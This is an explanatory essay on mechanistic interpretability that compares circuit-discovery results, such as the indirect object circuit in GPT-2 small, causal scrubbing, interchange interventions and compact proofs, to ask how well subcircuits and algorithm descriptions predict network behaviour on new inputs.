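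The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. One shows that different subcircuits can do a task equally well on average, and that their extra edges aren't specialised for particular words. The other shows that subcircuits can be right equally often but on different prompts. Both findings could be true of the same subcircuits. If so, researchers could use any of them to estimate how often the network succeeds, but would have to choose among them to predict its answer to a particular prompt.

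*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* also swapped internal states between prompts with rare and common words, and the network's answer followed the swapped state at least 94% of the time in the four larger models. But these swaps took place in the whole network, so they support the claim that the network handles both kinds of words in the same way, not that any two extracted subcircuits do. The paper leaves open whether the network contains several independent pathways or the searches just select different pieces of one redundant calculation.

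### The smallest exact abstraction

Jenner's claim that a unique smallest abstraction exists might seem to rule out rivals. The claim depends on his square commuting exactly. Suppose an abstraction has to predict some property $p$ of the state as the computation runs. Then two states $m$ and $m'$ can have the same abstract state only if

$$p(f^n(m)) = p(f^n(m')) \quad \text{for every } n \ge 0$$

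where $f^n$ means running $n$ steps. Grouping together all the states that satisfy this condition gives a valid abstraction. Any other valid abstraction must split these groups further, so this one is the smallest, and it is unique apart from the names of the abstract states.

For the program that repeatedly adds 3, the smallest abstraction that predicts whether the number is above 10 records how many steps remain until it exceeds 10. If the program can start from any number that is at least 0, this abstraction has five states.

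A similar argument works on the graph for abstractions that only keep or drop signals. If no dropped signal may affect a kept one, keeping a node requires keeping every node that feeds it. When two sets of nodes both contain the output and meet this condition, their intersection does too, so there is a single smallest set. But in a transformer every node feeds the output, so that set is the whole network.

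Neither argument holds once we allow errors. Suppose three states lead to outputs of 0, 0.4 and 0.8, and we may merge states whose outputs differ by at most 0.5. We can merge the first two or the last two, but not all three, so there are two equally small abstractions and no reason to prefer either. Intersections fail too. In the OR example, keeping either node is enough, but the two subcircuits share no nodes.

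Different subcircuits can all match a network's outputs exactly, as the 85 subcircuits for XOR do. Jenner's condition requires more than matching outputs, because it also applies to every intermediate state, including combinations of signals that no input produces. Even a unique abstraction may not show where the computation happens. If two nodes always carry the same value on real inputs, keeping either one gives us the same information about those inputs.

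### Choosing between the survivors

A practical response is to collect several subcircuits that pass the same tests and compare their predictions. Candidates that barely do the task, like many of Mahale's ten-edge subcircuits, should be discarded first. Repeating the search with new prompts, a different order of heads or a penalty on overlap can then produce alternatives worth comparing.

When subcircuits that pass the same tests agree on a prompt, there is more reason to trust their answer. Suppose two subcircuits each pick the wrong one of two names on 5% of prompts, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 9.5% of prompts, and when they agree, they will both be wrong only about 0.3% of the time. If mistakes are as unrelated as Mahale's kappa suggests, disagreement is a useful warning sign.

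Agreement between candidates is much weaker evidence of a correct prediction if the search gave them all the same bias. The two subcircuits in *All Circuits Lead to Rome* that always prefer the right name agree on every test sentence, but they would both mispredict any sentence on which GPT-2 small prefers the wrong name. Adding more subcircuits selected for right answers wouldn't reveal this error.

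When subcircuits that pass the same tests make different predictions, experiments on the whole network can show which predictions are right. The three-edge chain and Wang and colleagues' 26 heads both usually favour Mary over John, but they differ on what should happen when head 10.7's connection to the logits is cut. Everything in the chain passes through this head, so the cut should destroy the preference for Mary. In the larger subcircuit, the head works against Mary, so the cut should strengthen the preference. Tests on the whole network favour the larger subcircuit over the chain. When Wang and colleagues patched the connection, the logit difference went up. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* reports that the network still chose the right name 99.8% of the time after the connection was removed.

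(Removing any two of the chain's three edges lowers the network's accuracy to about 31%. Cutting one edge already breaks the chain, so losing this path can't explain why a second cut does so much more damage.)

Sometimes observation alone cannot separate two explanations. In ordinary indirect object sentences, the S-inhibition heads' token and position signals always favour the same name, so an explanation based only on the token signal predicts the same name as one based only on the position signal. Wang and colleagues separated the two explanations by making the signals conflict. The name the network predicted followed the position signal, but the token signal still affected how strongly that name was predicted over the other, so neither explanation is enough by itself.

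## Predicting behaviour on inputs the subcircuit was not built from

There are three ways to use a subcircuit that matches the network on one set of prompts to predict the network's behaviour on others. A researcher can run the subcircuit on new prompts from the same templates, with different names and objects. They can run it on altered prompts with a different structure that still have a right answer. Or they can use their understanding of how its parts work to predict which prompts the network will fail on.

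### A failure foreseen from the mechanism

Wang and colleagues made one prediction from the mechanism alone. In their account, GPT-2 small tells Mary and John apart by detecting that John occurs twice. If Mary also occurs twice, this signal should no longer favour her. They inserted a short sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part in which John gives something away. As a control, they inserted the same kind of sentence about John.

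| Prompts | Average logit difference | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Extra mention of John | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Extra mention of Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

The control shows that an extra sentence doesn't by itself increase the network's errors. As predicted, errors rise only when the sentence repeats Mary's name.

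Accuracy fell, as forecast, but by less than predicted. The three-step rule removes every repeated name, so it has no name left to output when both are repeated. If the network followed the rule exactly, it would favour neither name and would choose wrongly about half the time. The network still chose Mary on about three quarters of the prompts.

Wang and colleagues concede that the prompts are simple enough to find without the subcircuit, given enough effort. Someone who knew nothing about attention heads, but had noticed that GPT-2 tends to predict the name that appears less often in the prompt, would have predicted both the rise in errors and the control result. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that knowing the mechanism adds anything to knowing the behaviour. Wang and colleagues also found that the S-inhibition heads attend to the second Mary as well as the second John, which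 their analysis of the original prompts hadn't covered.

### When the subcircuit does better than the network

That experiment tested only the whole network. In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) also ran the 26-head subcircuit on similar prompts. They used 200 prompts with one mention of Mary, 200 with two ("Mary was happy") and 200 with three ("Mary was happy. Mary sat on a bench"). John appeared twice in every prompt.

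| Mentions of Mary | Logit difference, whole network | Logit difference, subcircuit | Subcircuit ÷ network |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | 0.90 |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.29 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 2.59 |

The network's preference for Mary weakens with each extra mention, while the subcircuit's hardly changes. The subcircuit gets the name right on nearly every prompt, although the rule it supposedly implements does not determine an answer.

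(The paper equates the 2.12 with the network preferring Mary about 89% of the time. In fact 89% is Mary's share of the two names' combined probability on a prompt with that logit difference. It isn't a count of prompts, so it doesn't conflict with the 23.4% of errors above. The drop in logit difference was also smaller here than with Wang and colleagues' inserted sentences, so the wording seems to matter.)

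The explanation is that the subcircuit keeps the duplicate token and induction heads only at the second John. The same heads could detect a repeated Mary at her second mention, but the subcircuit replaces their outputs there with averages, so it doesn't detect the repetition. The researchers' choice of which position to keep in effect determines which name the subcircuit suppresses, and on these prompts that name is always the wrong answer.

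Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", where S2 is the second mention of the subject. They treat it as a by-product of the ablation, not as something the network does. The attention patterns support this view. In the whole network, S-inhibition head 8.6 attends about equally to the second John and the second Mary, but in the subcircuit it attends more than twice as much to John. Heads 7.3 and 7.9 attend much more to John even in the whole network, which may be why GPT-2 still usually gets these prompts right.

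This flaw can't show up on the original templates, because only one name is repeated there and nothing at Mary's position needs suppressing. The subcircuit would keep passing no matter how many new names and objects someone tried in those templates.

The researchers repeated the path patching on the new prompts to find out how the network handles them. The same heads mattered in each class they examined, and no new name movers appeared. They then restored the paths from Mary's second mention to the three duplicate token heads and two previous token heads, which added 10 edges to the original 110. The extended subcircuit had a logit difference of 1.62, or 77% of the network's. For prompts with three mentions of Mary, adding 20 edges gave a logit difference of 0.97, or 79% of the network's.

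The paper also reports that the new subcircuits share 92% and 85% of their edges with the original one. These figures are weak evidence of reuse, because the researchers kept all 110 original edges and added more. Adding any 10 edges would have given an overlap of 92%. The path patching is better evidence that GPT-2 reuses the heads.

The list of heads carried over to the new prompts, but the list of positions and the three-step rule did not. All three sets of prompts would fit better with a description in which the heads detect any repeated name and each repetition weakens that name without eliminating it.

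Even that description would leave out an effect of word order. With two mentions of Mary, the network's logit difference was 2.83 when her name came first and 1.20 when John's did. Nainani and colleagues point to head 2.2, a previous token head, which puts about 0.57 of its attention on the first-mentioned name and 0.26 on the other. It isn't clear how this would favour Mary's name, since a stronger record of its first mention should, if anything, make its repetition easier to detect and suppress. They leave the details to future work.

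### Moving subcircuits between versions of a task

*Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (Rai, Geva and Yao, 2026) tested transfer on a larger scale. The researchers wrote 32 variants of four tasks, searched for a separate subcircuit on each variant in up to three models, and scored it on the other variants. Each subcircuit kept 5% of the network's edges. The table shows how subcircuits found in GPT-2 small on ordinary two-person indirect object prompts scored on altered prompts. They came from two searches, one using EAP-IG, the gradient method described earlier, and the other patching every edge separately.

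| Altered prompts | EAP-IG: own subcircuit | EAP-IG: ordinary subcircuit | Edge patching: own subcircuit | Edge patching: ordinary subcircuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra mention of Mary | 0.56 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Passive ("John was given a drink by") | 0.52 | 0.55 | 1.02 | 0.83 |
| Three people | 0.56 | 0.42 | 1.06 | 0.77 |
| Letters ("Person X", "Person Y") | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.62 |

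The scores are rescaled faithfulness, so 1 is a perfect match. On prompts that mention Mary again, the ordinary subcircuit does as well as one found on those prompts, and it doesn't overshoot the network. When these subcircuits include an edge, they include it at every token position, so the heads can detect a repeated name wherever it occurs. This supports the idea that the problem with the 26-head version came from fixing the positions in advance.

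The ordinary subcircuit fails more clearly on the letter prompts. Under both searches, it loses about 0.3 relative to the letter subcircuit on these prompts, and the letter subcircuit does worse than the ordinary one on sentences with names. One possible reason is that the letter prompts end in "Person", which also comes just before each letter earlier in the prompt, so the network could complete that pattern in addition to using its usual method.

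A network getting the right answer on new inputs doesn't show that the subcircuit still explains its behaviour. GPT-2 small got 99.8% of the letter prompts right, although the subcircuit didn't transfer to them, and only 68.4% of the prompts with an extra Mary, where the subcircuit did transfer.

Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants across all tasks and models. They counted a transfer as a failure if the imported subcircuit scored below the variant's own by more than a noise threshold, which they estimated by resampling the test prompts. Both subcircuits transferred in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in 7. The results depended heavily on the task. All nine pairs for completing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions, but only three of the 21 indirect object pairs did.

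One of the largest losses came in entity binding, where the model reads a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and then says what a given box contains. The task definition treats questions about different boxes alike, but the subcircuits found for the first and eighth of eight boxes differed. In Qwen2.5-7B, the subcircuit found on questions about the first box scored 0.27 on questions about the eighth, while the one found on questions about the eighth scored 0.93.

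The 86 one-way results are harder to interpret because the test compares each imported subcircuit with the local one. In GPT-2 small, the EAP-IG subcircuit from passive sentences scored 0.72 on active sentences with John first, higher than its 0.52 on passive sentences. This still counts as a failed transfer because the local subcircuit scored 0.85. The search seems to have found a poor subcircuit on the passive prompts, so the failure is weak evidence about whether the network handles the two kinds of sentence differently.

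The test also does not penalise overshooting. Qwen's subcircuit for lists of eight boxes scored 1.98 on lists of two, so it produced almost twice the network's effect, but it still passes. The noise threshold does not include variation from repeating the search on different prompts. Searches on two separate halves of the same variant gave subcircuits with a Jaccard overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either) of 0.58. The median overlap between different variants was only slightly lower, at 0.54 for pairs that transferred both ways and 0.55 for pairs that transferred one way.

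The seven pairs that failed in both directions are more convincing, because a difference in quality between the two subcircuits can't explain both failures. Their median overlap was 0.45. They include names paired with letters in all three models, and three pairs of box positions.

### One subcircuit for each way of doing the task

Searching on a mixture of variants may produce a subcircuit that predicts the network well on all of them, but Rai and colleagues show that it can also hide that the network works in more than one way. They mixed equal numbers of indirect object and sequence completion prompts and searched GPT-2 small for a single subcircuit. It scored 0.63 on each task. The subcircuit for sequence completion alone had scored −0.47 on indirect objects, worse than ablating everything.

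The mixed subcircuit simply combined the other two. Of its edges, 39% were only in the indirect object subcircuit, 32% only in the sequence completion one, 27% in both and 2% in neither. Someone who saw only the two scores of 0.63 might conclude that one mechanism performs both tasks.

Their remedy is to sort the prompts before searching:

1. Use a gradient method to score how much each edge matters on each prompt.
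2. For each prompt, keep the smallest set of edges that accounts for 99% of the total score.
3. Compress these sets into 20 numbers per prompt, and group prompts with similar numbers.
4. Search for a separate subcircuit in each group.

This separated different tasks cleanly. On GPT-2's mixture of indirect object and sequence completion prompts, none of the seven resulting groups contained prompts from both tasks. It separated variants of one task less well. For the seven pairs that failed in both directions, most prompts landed in groups dominated by one variant, but only four pairs yielded subcircuits that clearly specialised in different variants. Random grouping separated two of the seven about as well. On the other pairs, sorting wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

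The researchers also specified the number of groups when they used the method to sort variants of one task, but someone working with unfamiliar prompts wouldn't know that number.

The biggest gap for prediction is that the method has no rule yet for choosing which subcircuit to use on a new prompt. Rai and colleagues list this as an open question. One could score the edges on the new prompt and find the nearest group, but that requires running the whole network, which already produces the answer. A useful rule would have to depend on something visible in the prompt itself, such as which box the question asks about.

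### Bad cases behind an average

A subcircuit can fail badly on some new prompts from the original templates, even though these should be the easiest to predict. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looked for the worst cases in three published subcircuits, for the indirect object, Greater-Than and Python documentation tasks. It replaced the discarded signals with those from a donor prompt and measured the KL divergence between the network's output and the subcircuit's.

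When the donor sentence had the same place and object as the original, the indirect object subcircuit's average divergence was 0.59, with a standard deviation of 0.53. The worst of a million pairs had a divergence of about 8.8, which is 15.47 standard deviations above the average. In the worst cases, the subcircuit confidently predicted either the giver's name or a name from the donor sentence, while the network predicted the correct name.

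Their main experiment allowed donors with any place and object, pairing 1,000 prompts with 1,000 donors:

| Subcircuit | Average divergence | 99th percentile | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Indirect object | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |

The researchers defend the freer choice of donors by arguing that the three-step rule gives the place and object no role, so changing them shouldn't matter. That is a fair test of the rule. But with these donors, the average for indirect objects rises from 0.59 to 5.15, so the subcircuit now does badly on average, not only in individual bad cases.

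The listed outputs also suggest another explanation for the worst cases. In eight of the ten worst pairs, the subcircuit's top prediction was "them". The donor sentences mention three different people, as in "Samuel and Adam went to the garden. Daniel gave a drink to", and "them" is a natural continuation. The discarded parts seem to have carried this tendency over from the donor. These cases show that the subcircuit doesn't determine what kind of word comes next, but leave open which of the two original names it would have ranked higher.

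The sizes of the divergences should also be read with some caution. In one of the ten pairs, the listed divergence is 13.50, even though the network and the subcircuit both rank "Allison" first by clear margins. Two next-word distributions that agree on a clear favourite should have a much smaller divergence.

uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso noticed that the worst prompts often involve a kiss or a necklace, and suggest that parts outside the subcircuit become active in romantic contexts. They offer further analysis in support, but the list of ten is thin evidence. It contains only six different prompts, of which three involve a basketball, two a necklace and one a kiss. In all six a man gives something to a woman, and the donor sentences contain only men's names, so the gender of the names might matter as much as the object.

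The Greater-Than subcircuit did much better. Even in its ten worst cases, its top-ranked year matched the network's. The cause of these bad cases was also predictable from the task. A prompt about a war that began in 1694 allows only the endings 95 to 99, while a donor prompt with a start year of 1601 allows nearly any ending. Signals from the donor therefore spread the subcircuit's probability over many years that the network rules out.

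Average scores can't rule out rare failures, but a large enough sample can bound how common they are. Suppose a researcher measures the divergence on $n$ independently drawn prompts and sorts the results. Let $x_p$ be the true value that a fraction $p$ of all prompts stay below, and let $\hat{x}_p$ be the result at rank $\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil$, slightly higher in the list than $p$ alone would suggest. Then for a continuous distribution

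$$\Pr(\hat{x}_p \ge x_p) = F_{\text{Binom}}\big(\lceil (p+\epsilon)n \rceil - 1;\; n,\, p\big)$$

where $F_{\text{Binom}}$ is the cumulative binomial distribution. The estimate is too low only if unusually many of the sampled prompts fall below $x_p$, and the formula gives the chance that this doesn't happen. With $p = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.005$, a sample of 1,049 prompts is enough for 95% confidence. In practice, the researcher takes the sixth-largest divergence and can be 95% sure that at most 1% of prompts do worse.

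The guarantee doesn't limit how large the errors can be in that last 1%. It also covers only the distribution the sample was drawn from, so a thousand sentences from the original templates can't bound the errors on prompts that mention Mary twice.

### Internal structure against surface fit

Jenner hypothesizes that copying a network's internal structure is the most tractable way to get predictions that hold up on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, give a reason not to assume this. They trained transformers on tasks including code completion and Dyck languages (strings of correctly nested brackets), using controlled datasets that held out particular kinds of input for testing. They then simplified the models' internal representations, for example by reducing the number of dimensions or clustering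 similar states, and checked whether the simplified models still behaved like the originals.

The simplified models matched the originals better on familiar kinds of input than on held-out ones. Sometimes the simplified model failed on new inputs that the original handled, and sometimes it did better than the original, which is just as much of a problem for anyone trying to predict the original's mistakes. The 26-head subcircuit has this second problem, since it still strongly favours Mary on prompts that weaken GPT-2's preference for that name.

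These simplifications came from the networks' own internals, so starting from the internals doesn't guarantee good predictions on other inputs. But the results don't contradict Jenner's claim, because it is comparative. Testing it requires comparing a structural model with one that only imitates the outputs, to see which predicts better on new inputs.

The prompts with extra mentions of Mary allow a small comparison of this kind. The crudest surface prediction is that the average logit difference will stay at 3.48, the value Nainani and colleagues measured on ordinary prompts. This prediction is too high by 1.37 with two mentions of Mary and by 2.26 with three. The 26-head subcircuit's prediction is too high by 0.60 and 1.95, so the subcircuit seems to do better.

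However, the subcircuit's prediction is 0.37 too low on ordinary prompts, which happens to offset part of its error when Mary is mentioned two or three times. After correcting for this constant gap, the prediction is too high by 0.97 with two mentions and by 2.31 with three. The subcircuit keeps some advantage with two mentions but has none with three.

A slightly better surface rule is that GPT-2 prefers the name with fewer mentions. This rule correctly predicts that each extra mention of Mary weakens the preference for her, which the subcircuit mostly fails to predict. But it also predicts a tie when Mary is mentioned twice and a preference for John when she is mentioned three times, while GPT-2 still favours Mary on average in both cases. Reasoning from what each head does predicts the same decline but not which name GPT-2 will favour, because it doesn't specify how much each repetition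 matters.

The subcircuits with restored edges come much closer, with errors of 0.50 and 0.25. But the researchers chose those edges after seeing how the network behaved on the same kinds of prompt, so these results don't yet count as successful predictions. A fairer test would be to keep the extended subcircuit unchanged, record its logit differences for prompts with four Marys or three Johns, and only then run GPT-2 on them.

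## From the retained parts to a description of the algorithm

The 26 heads of the indirect object circuit have about five million weights, too many for anyone to predict the heads' behavior by reading them. Researchers therefore replace the heads with a description, such as "these heads find the repeated name and steer attention away from it". This description is a second abstraction, and it can be wrong even if the subcircuit is perfectly faithful. Running the 26 heads with their real weights can't reveal the error, because that run doesn't use the description.

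### Swapping signals that should mean the same thing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a way to test the description itself. Researchers first write the description as a small graph, whose nodes are variables such as "the name that occurs only once". They then state which part of the network corresponds to each variable. If the description is right, two kinds of swap should leave the network's performance unchanged:

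- If a variable has the same value on two prompts, the corresponding part's signal on one prompt can replace its signal on the other.
- If a signal has no role in the description, it can come from any prompt.

Causal scrubbing makes as many of these swaps as possible in a single run, working backwards from the output. This is stricter than resampling only the discarded part, because it also replaces signals inside the subcircuit.

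Take a description of the indirect object task with two variables. The S-inhibition heads represent whether the repeated name came first or second in the opening pair. The name movers represent the name that occurs only once, which they get from the S-inhibition signal and the two names in order. For the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", one run might go like this:

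1. Pick a random prompt on which the name that occurs once is also Mary, such as "When Paul and Mary went to the school, Paul gave a ring to". The name movers will now work on this prompt instead.
2. For everything else that feeds the logits directly, use signals from another random prompt, such as "When Anna and Tom went to the office, Tom gave a bone to".
3. In the Paul prompt, the repeated name came first. Pick a random prompt that shares this feature, such as "When Lisa and Mark went to the garden, Lisa gave a book to", and send its S-inhibition signals to the name movers.
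4. Pick a random prompt that opens with Paul and Mary in that order, and take the name movers' keys and values at those two names from it. Their remaining inputs come from yet another random prompt.
5. Run the name movers on this mixture, compute the logits, and subtract John's logit from Mary's.

The original sentence determines the right answer but supplies none of the signals in this run. If the description is right, the S-inhibition signals steer the name movers away from the first name, so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name. Researchers average the result over many runs. A description that also covered the duplicate token and induction heads would require further swaps before the third step.

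The earlier experiments by Wang and colleagues give a rough idea of how much the third step would lower the logit difference. In the formula they fitted, the logit difference is 3.30 when the S-inhibition heads carry both of their usual signals, and 2.31, or 30% lower, when the position is right but the signal about which name is repeated comes from unrelated names. So the two-variable description leaves something out. Adding the repeated name to the first variable would fix this, but the third step could then use only prompts that repeat Paul in first place, and the score would rise partly because the test changes less.

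A description in which every part depends on the whole prompt allows no swaps, so it gets a perfect score. The same thing happens if no other prompt in the dataset gives a variable the same value. A high score therefore means little unless the description also allowed many swaps. The indirect object circuit didn't get a high score. In a later comment on the post, one of its authors calls Redwood Research's results for this circuit "mediocre".

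### Reading the score

The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* turns the result into a percentage of the loss recovered:

$$\frac{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{shuffled}} - L_{\text{network}}}$$

$L_{\text{network}}$ is the network's normal loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its loss after the swaps, and $L_{\text{shuffled}}$ is its loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the prompts. The result is 100% if the swaps leave the loss unchanged and 0% if they raise it to $L_{\text{shuffled}}$, but it can fall outside this range.

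The percentage is easy to overrate. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and a classifier always puts 99% probability on the right one. Its loss, the average of $-\ln p$ for the right label, is 0.01. Shuffling the labels means it puts 99% on the wrong label half the time, which raises the loss to 2.31. A classifier that ignores its input and always gives each label 50% has a loss of 0.69, so it recovers 70% on this scale.

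Redwood Research tested a small transformer that decides whether a string of parentheses is balanced. According to the description, two heads check that the string opens with "(" and has equal numbers of each parenthesis, while a third checks that no closing parenthesis comes too early. Versions that detailed how only one of these checks works recovered 84% and 88% of the loss, while the version that detailed both recovered 72%. The network was extremely confident, with a normal loss of 0.0003. If its two labels were equally common, always answering 50–50 would recover more than 80%. A scrubbed network that stays confident can be right on most strings and still have a higher loss than a hedged guess, so scoring below 80% doesn't make the description worthless. But the 72% isn't the share of the network that the researchers understood. One of them later wrote that their biggest regret was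 having thought they knew how to interpret these numbers.

A description can also pass when it shouldn't. In the second step above, the negative name movers run on a random prompt, so they no longer suppress Mary in particular. This improves task performance and can hide damage from the other swaps. The researchers suggest letting an adversary add detail to the description wherever doing so changes the score most, which would expose parts like these that the description had ignored.

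Causal scrubbing can't distinguish between two features that always go together in the data, either. Within one sentence template, a description based on the distance between the two Johns would get the same score as one based on whether the first John comes before or after "and".

### A standard account that recovered 35%

In the standard account of induction heads, a previous token head marks "ley" in "Dursley" as the token that came after "Durs". When "Durs" appears again, the induction head matches it to that mark and copies "ley".

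*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this account on a two-layer transformer without MLP layers, using web text that ended in tokens for which induction is often helpful. The account implies that an induction head's queries and values depend only on the tokens' own vectors, and that its keys depend only on the previous token head. The model's normal loss was 0.160. Running the induction heads on an unrelated text raised it to 0.213. The percentages show how much of this difference of 0.053 each description restored:

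| Description | Queries only | Keys only | Values only | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Add the other first-layer heads, with their average attention to the current and previous token | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave four first-layer heads unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
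| Instead, treat three of those heads as attending only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

For each of the first three columns, the researchers tested one part of the description and left the head's other inputs alone. The 35% for the standard account is close to the product of its three separate scores, 0.51 × 0.79 × 0.90 = 0.36. Three claims that each seem tolerable can therefore combine into a poor overall description.

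The standard account is partly right, since the better descriptions build on it. But it leaves out that these heads match on more than one token and use information from many first-layer heads. The researchers asked some of the people who had proposed the account to guess its score, and their guesses were about right, so specialists already knew the account was rough.

The last description scores five points below the previous one, but the researchers prefer it because it is more specific. The three heads mostly attend to earlier copies of the current token. In the first layer, a copy has the same vector as the current token, so attending to either has the same effect.

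These tests covered only where each head's information comes from. A description of what the information means would allow more swaps and probably score lower.

Another commenter on the Redwood Research post applied a version of causal scrubbing to the published account of a small network that does modular addition, and found that the account held up quite well. The author who called the indirect object results mediocre thinks that nobody has yet produced a very faithful explanation of a network beyond toy models, and writes that results like those led the team to give up interpretability research.

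### Predicting a change

Causal scrubbing swaps only signals that the description treats as interchangeable, so the predicted effect is always "no change". Interchange interventions, which Geiger and colleagues use to test for causal abstraction, also swap signals that it treats as different, so the description has to predict the resulting output.

Suppose the original prompt is again the one about Mary and John, and the S-inhibition signals come from the prompt in which the first name, Lisa, is repeated. The first variable in the two-variable description changes from "second" to "first", so the rule should remove Mary and output John. Wang and colleagues' formula gives a logit difference of −2.31 for this case, so on average the network gives John a higher logit than Mary, as expected.

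The score is usually the share of swaps for which the network and the description give the same answer:

$$\Pr_{x,\,x'}\Big[\,M\big(x \mid h \leftarrow h(x')\big) = A\big(x \mid v \leftarrow v(x')\big)\Big]$$

Here $M$ is the network's top answer, $A$ is the description's answer, $h$ is the signal that corresponds to the variable $v$, and $x'$ is the prompt that supplies the swapped values.

The two-variable description does well on the interchange test, although it would lose about 30% of the logit difference under causal scrubbing. The interchange test counts only which name gets the higher logit, and the missing token signal is too weak to change that. The interchange result is therefore more useful for predicting the network's choice after an edit, but the scrubbing loss matters more for predicting the size of the logit difference.

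The interchange test can also catch an error that causal scrubbing misses. As a commenter on the post pointed out, causal scrubbing never compares the network's output with the description's. It uses the description only to decide which prompts count as equivalent. If someone changed the rule to "output the repeated name" but kept the same groups of prompts, causal scrubbing would allow the same swaps and give the same score. In an interchange test, the changed rule would predict the wrong name.

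### Maps that can match anything

An interchange test requires knowing where in the network a variable is stored. Stanford AI Lab's *Seeking human-intelligible explanations* calls this a clear limitation of early work, because researchers had to guess which alignments to test and could miss real structure by guessing wrong. Researchers can instead train a map that recombines a layer's signals into new coordinates, swap some of these coordinates, and convert the result back. But a flexible enough map can create the structure it is supposed to find.

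The theorem in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, discussed earlier, shows how serious this is. Under fairly mild assumptions, unrestricted reversible maps can match any network to any algorithm. Two of the assumptions suggest why. One is that different inputs produce different signals in each layer, so a map can in principle recover the whole input and calculate the variable's value itself. The other is that every output is reachable from each layer, so after a swap the map can produce signals that the rest of the network will turn into the required answer. The map then performs the algorithm's computation, while the network only stores the input and produces the output.

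The experiments confirm that this happens in practice. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached 100% interchange accuracy on the indirect object task. These models had never been trained, so they can't have learned to find a repeated name. The smallest trained Pythia models can't do the task either, but they could also be matched to the algorithm.

The usual reply is to restrict the maps. The strictest restriction allows a map only to select neurons or heads, as a subcircuit does. A looser one allows linear maps, which can rotate the coordinates but can't calculate much. According to the paper, linear maps do avoid the problem, but this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. A researcher who allows only linear maps may therefore reject a correct description.

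Reporting how complicated a map has to be to produce a match may be more informative. In the paper's experiments, the complexity needed for a perfect match on the indirect object task fell during training. Comparing a trained network with untrained copies, using the same kind of map, would show how much of the match comes from the map alone.

Causal scrubbing has no trained map, because it only moves existing signals between prompts. But it lets researchers rewrite the network's graph in any form that gives the same outputs, and *Causal scrubbing* acknowledges in its appendix that a giant lookup table would qualify. Restricting maps but allowing any rewrite would leave a similar loophole.

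The choice of maps also matters for comparing networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* studies when interpretations of different networks count as the same. With unrestricted maps, any two networks that meet the theorem's conditions share every interpretation, so the comparison is meaningless.

### Proofs as a measure of understanding

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, judge a description by how much it shortens a proof about the network. They want to prove that

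$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[f(x, M(x))\big] \ge b$$

where $f$ is 1 if the network's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so $b$ is a guaranteed minimum accuracy. Each proof has two parts. A program computes $b$ from the network's weights, and a mathematical argument shows that the program never returns more than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. Nearly all of the proof's length lies in running the program, so the researchers measure length by counting arithmetic operations.

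It is possible to prove a network's exact accuracy without understanding the network, by running it on every input. Understanding how the network works makes most of those runs unnecessary. The value of a description therefore depends on how much computation it saves and how much it lowers the guaranteed accuracy.

The researchers trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each had one layer, one attention head and no MLP layers, and their average accuracy was 99.92%. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by 1 multiplies its attention relative to the others by about 3.4. If the numbers are 40, 39, 39 and 39, the head puts about 53% of its attention on 40, and if the other three are 30, it puts nearly all of it there.

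There are about 16.8 million possible sequences. The first shortcut relies on the head's output being a weighted average of what it copies from each position. This means that if the network is right on certain simpler versions of a sequence, it must be right on the sequence itself. These versions contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so the number of cases to check grows with the cube of the vocabulary size instead of its fourth power. The sub-cubic proofs reduce the work further by using the rest of the description, including that attention depends almost entirely on how large a number is.

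| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Operations (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 99.92% | $2^{47}$ |
| Cubic | 95.3% | $2^{25}$ |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | $2^{21}$ |
| Sub-cubic, without the trick explained below | 34.9% | $2^{21}$ |

The cubic proof needs about four million times less computation than checking every sequence, and its guarantee is less than five percentage points lower. Reducing the computation by another factor of 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks' real accuracy is the same in every row. The guarantee falls because the shorter proofs can't rule out as many errors.

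A proof must account for the worst case in any part of the network it doesn't explain. Gross and colleagues compare this to ablating the unexplained parts with the most damaging replacement possible.

The trick in the table uses knowledge of the structure to reduce this pessimism. Suppose one part of the network adds $y$ to a score, and another adds $-y$ plus a small error, where $y$ can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always within that small error of 0. But taking the worst case for each part separately means using $y = 0$ in the first and $y = 10$ in the second, which gives a total of about −10. If we know that the second part varies mainly with $y$, we can move its average for each $y$ into the first part, where it cancels. Then only the small error needs a worst case. Applying this idea to the real networks raised the guarantee from 34.9% to 70.2%, with about the same amount of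 computation.

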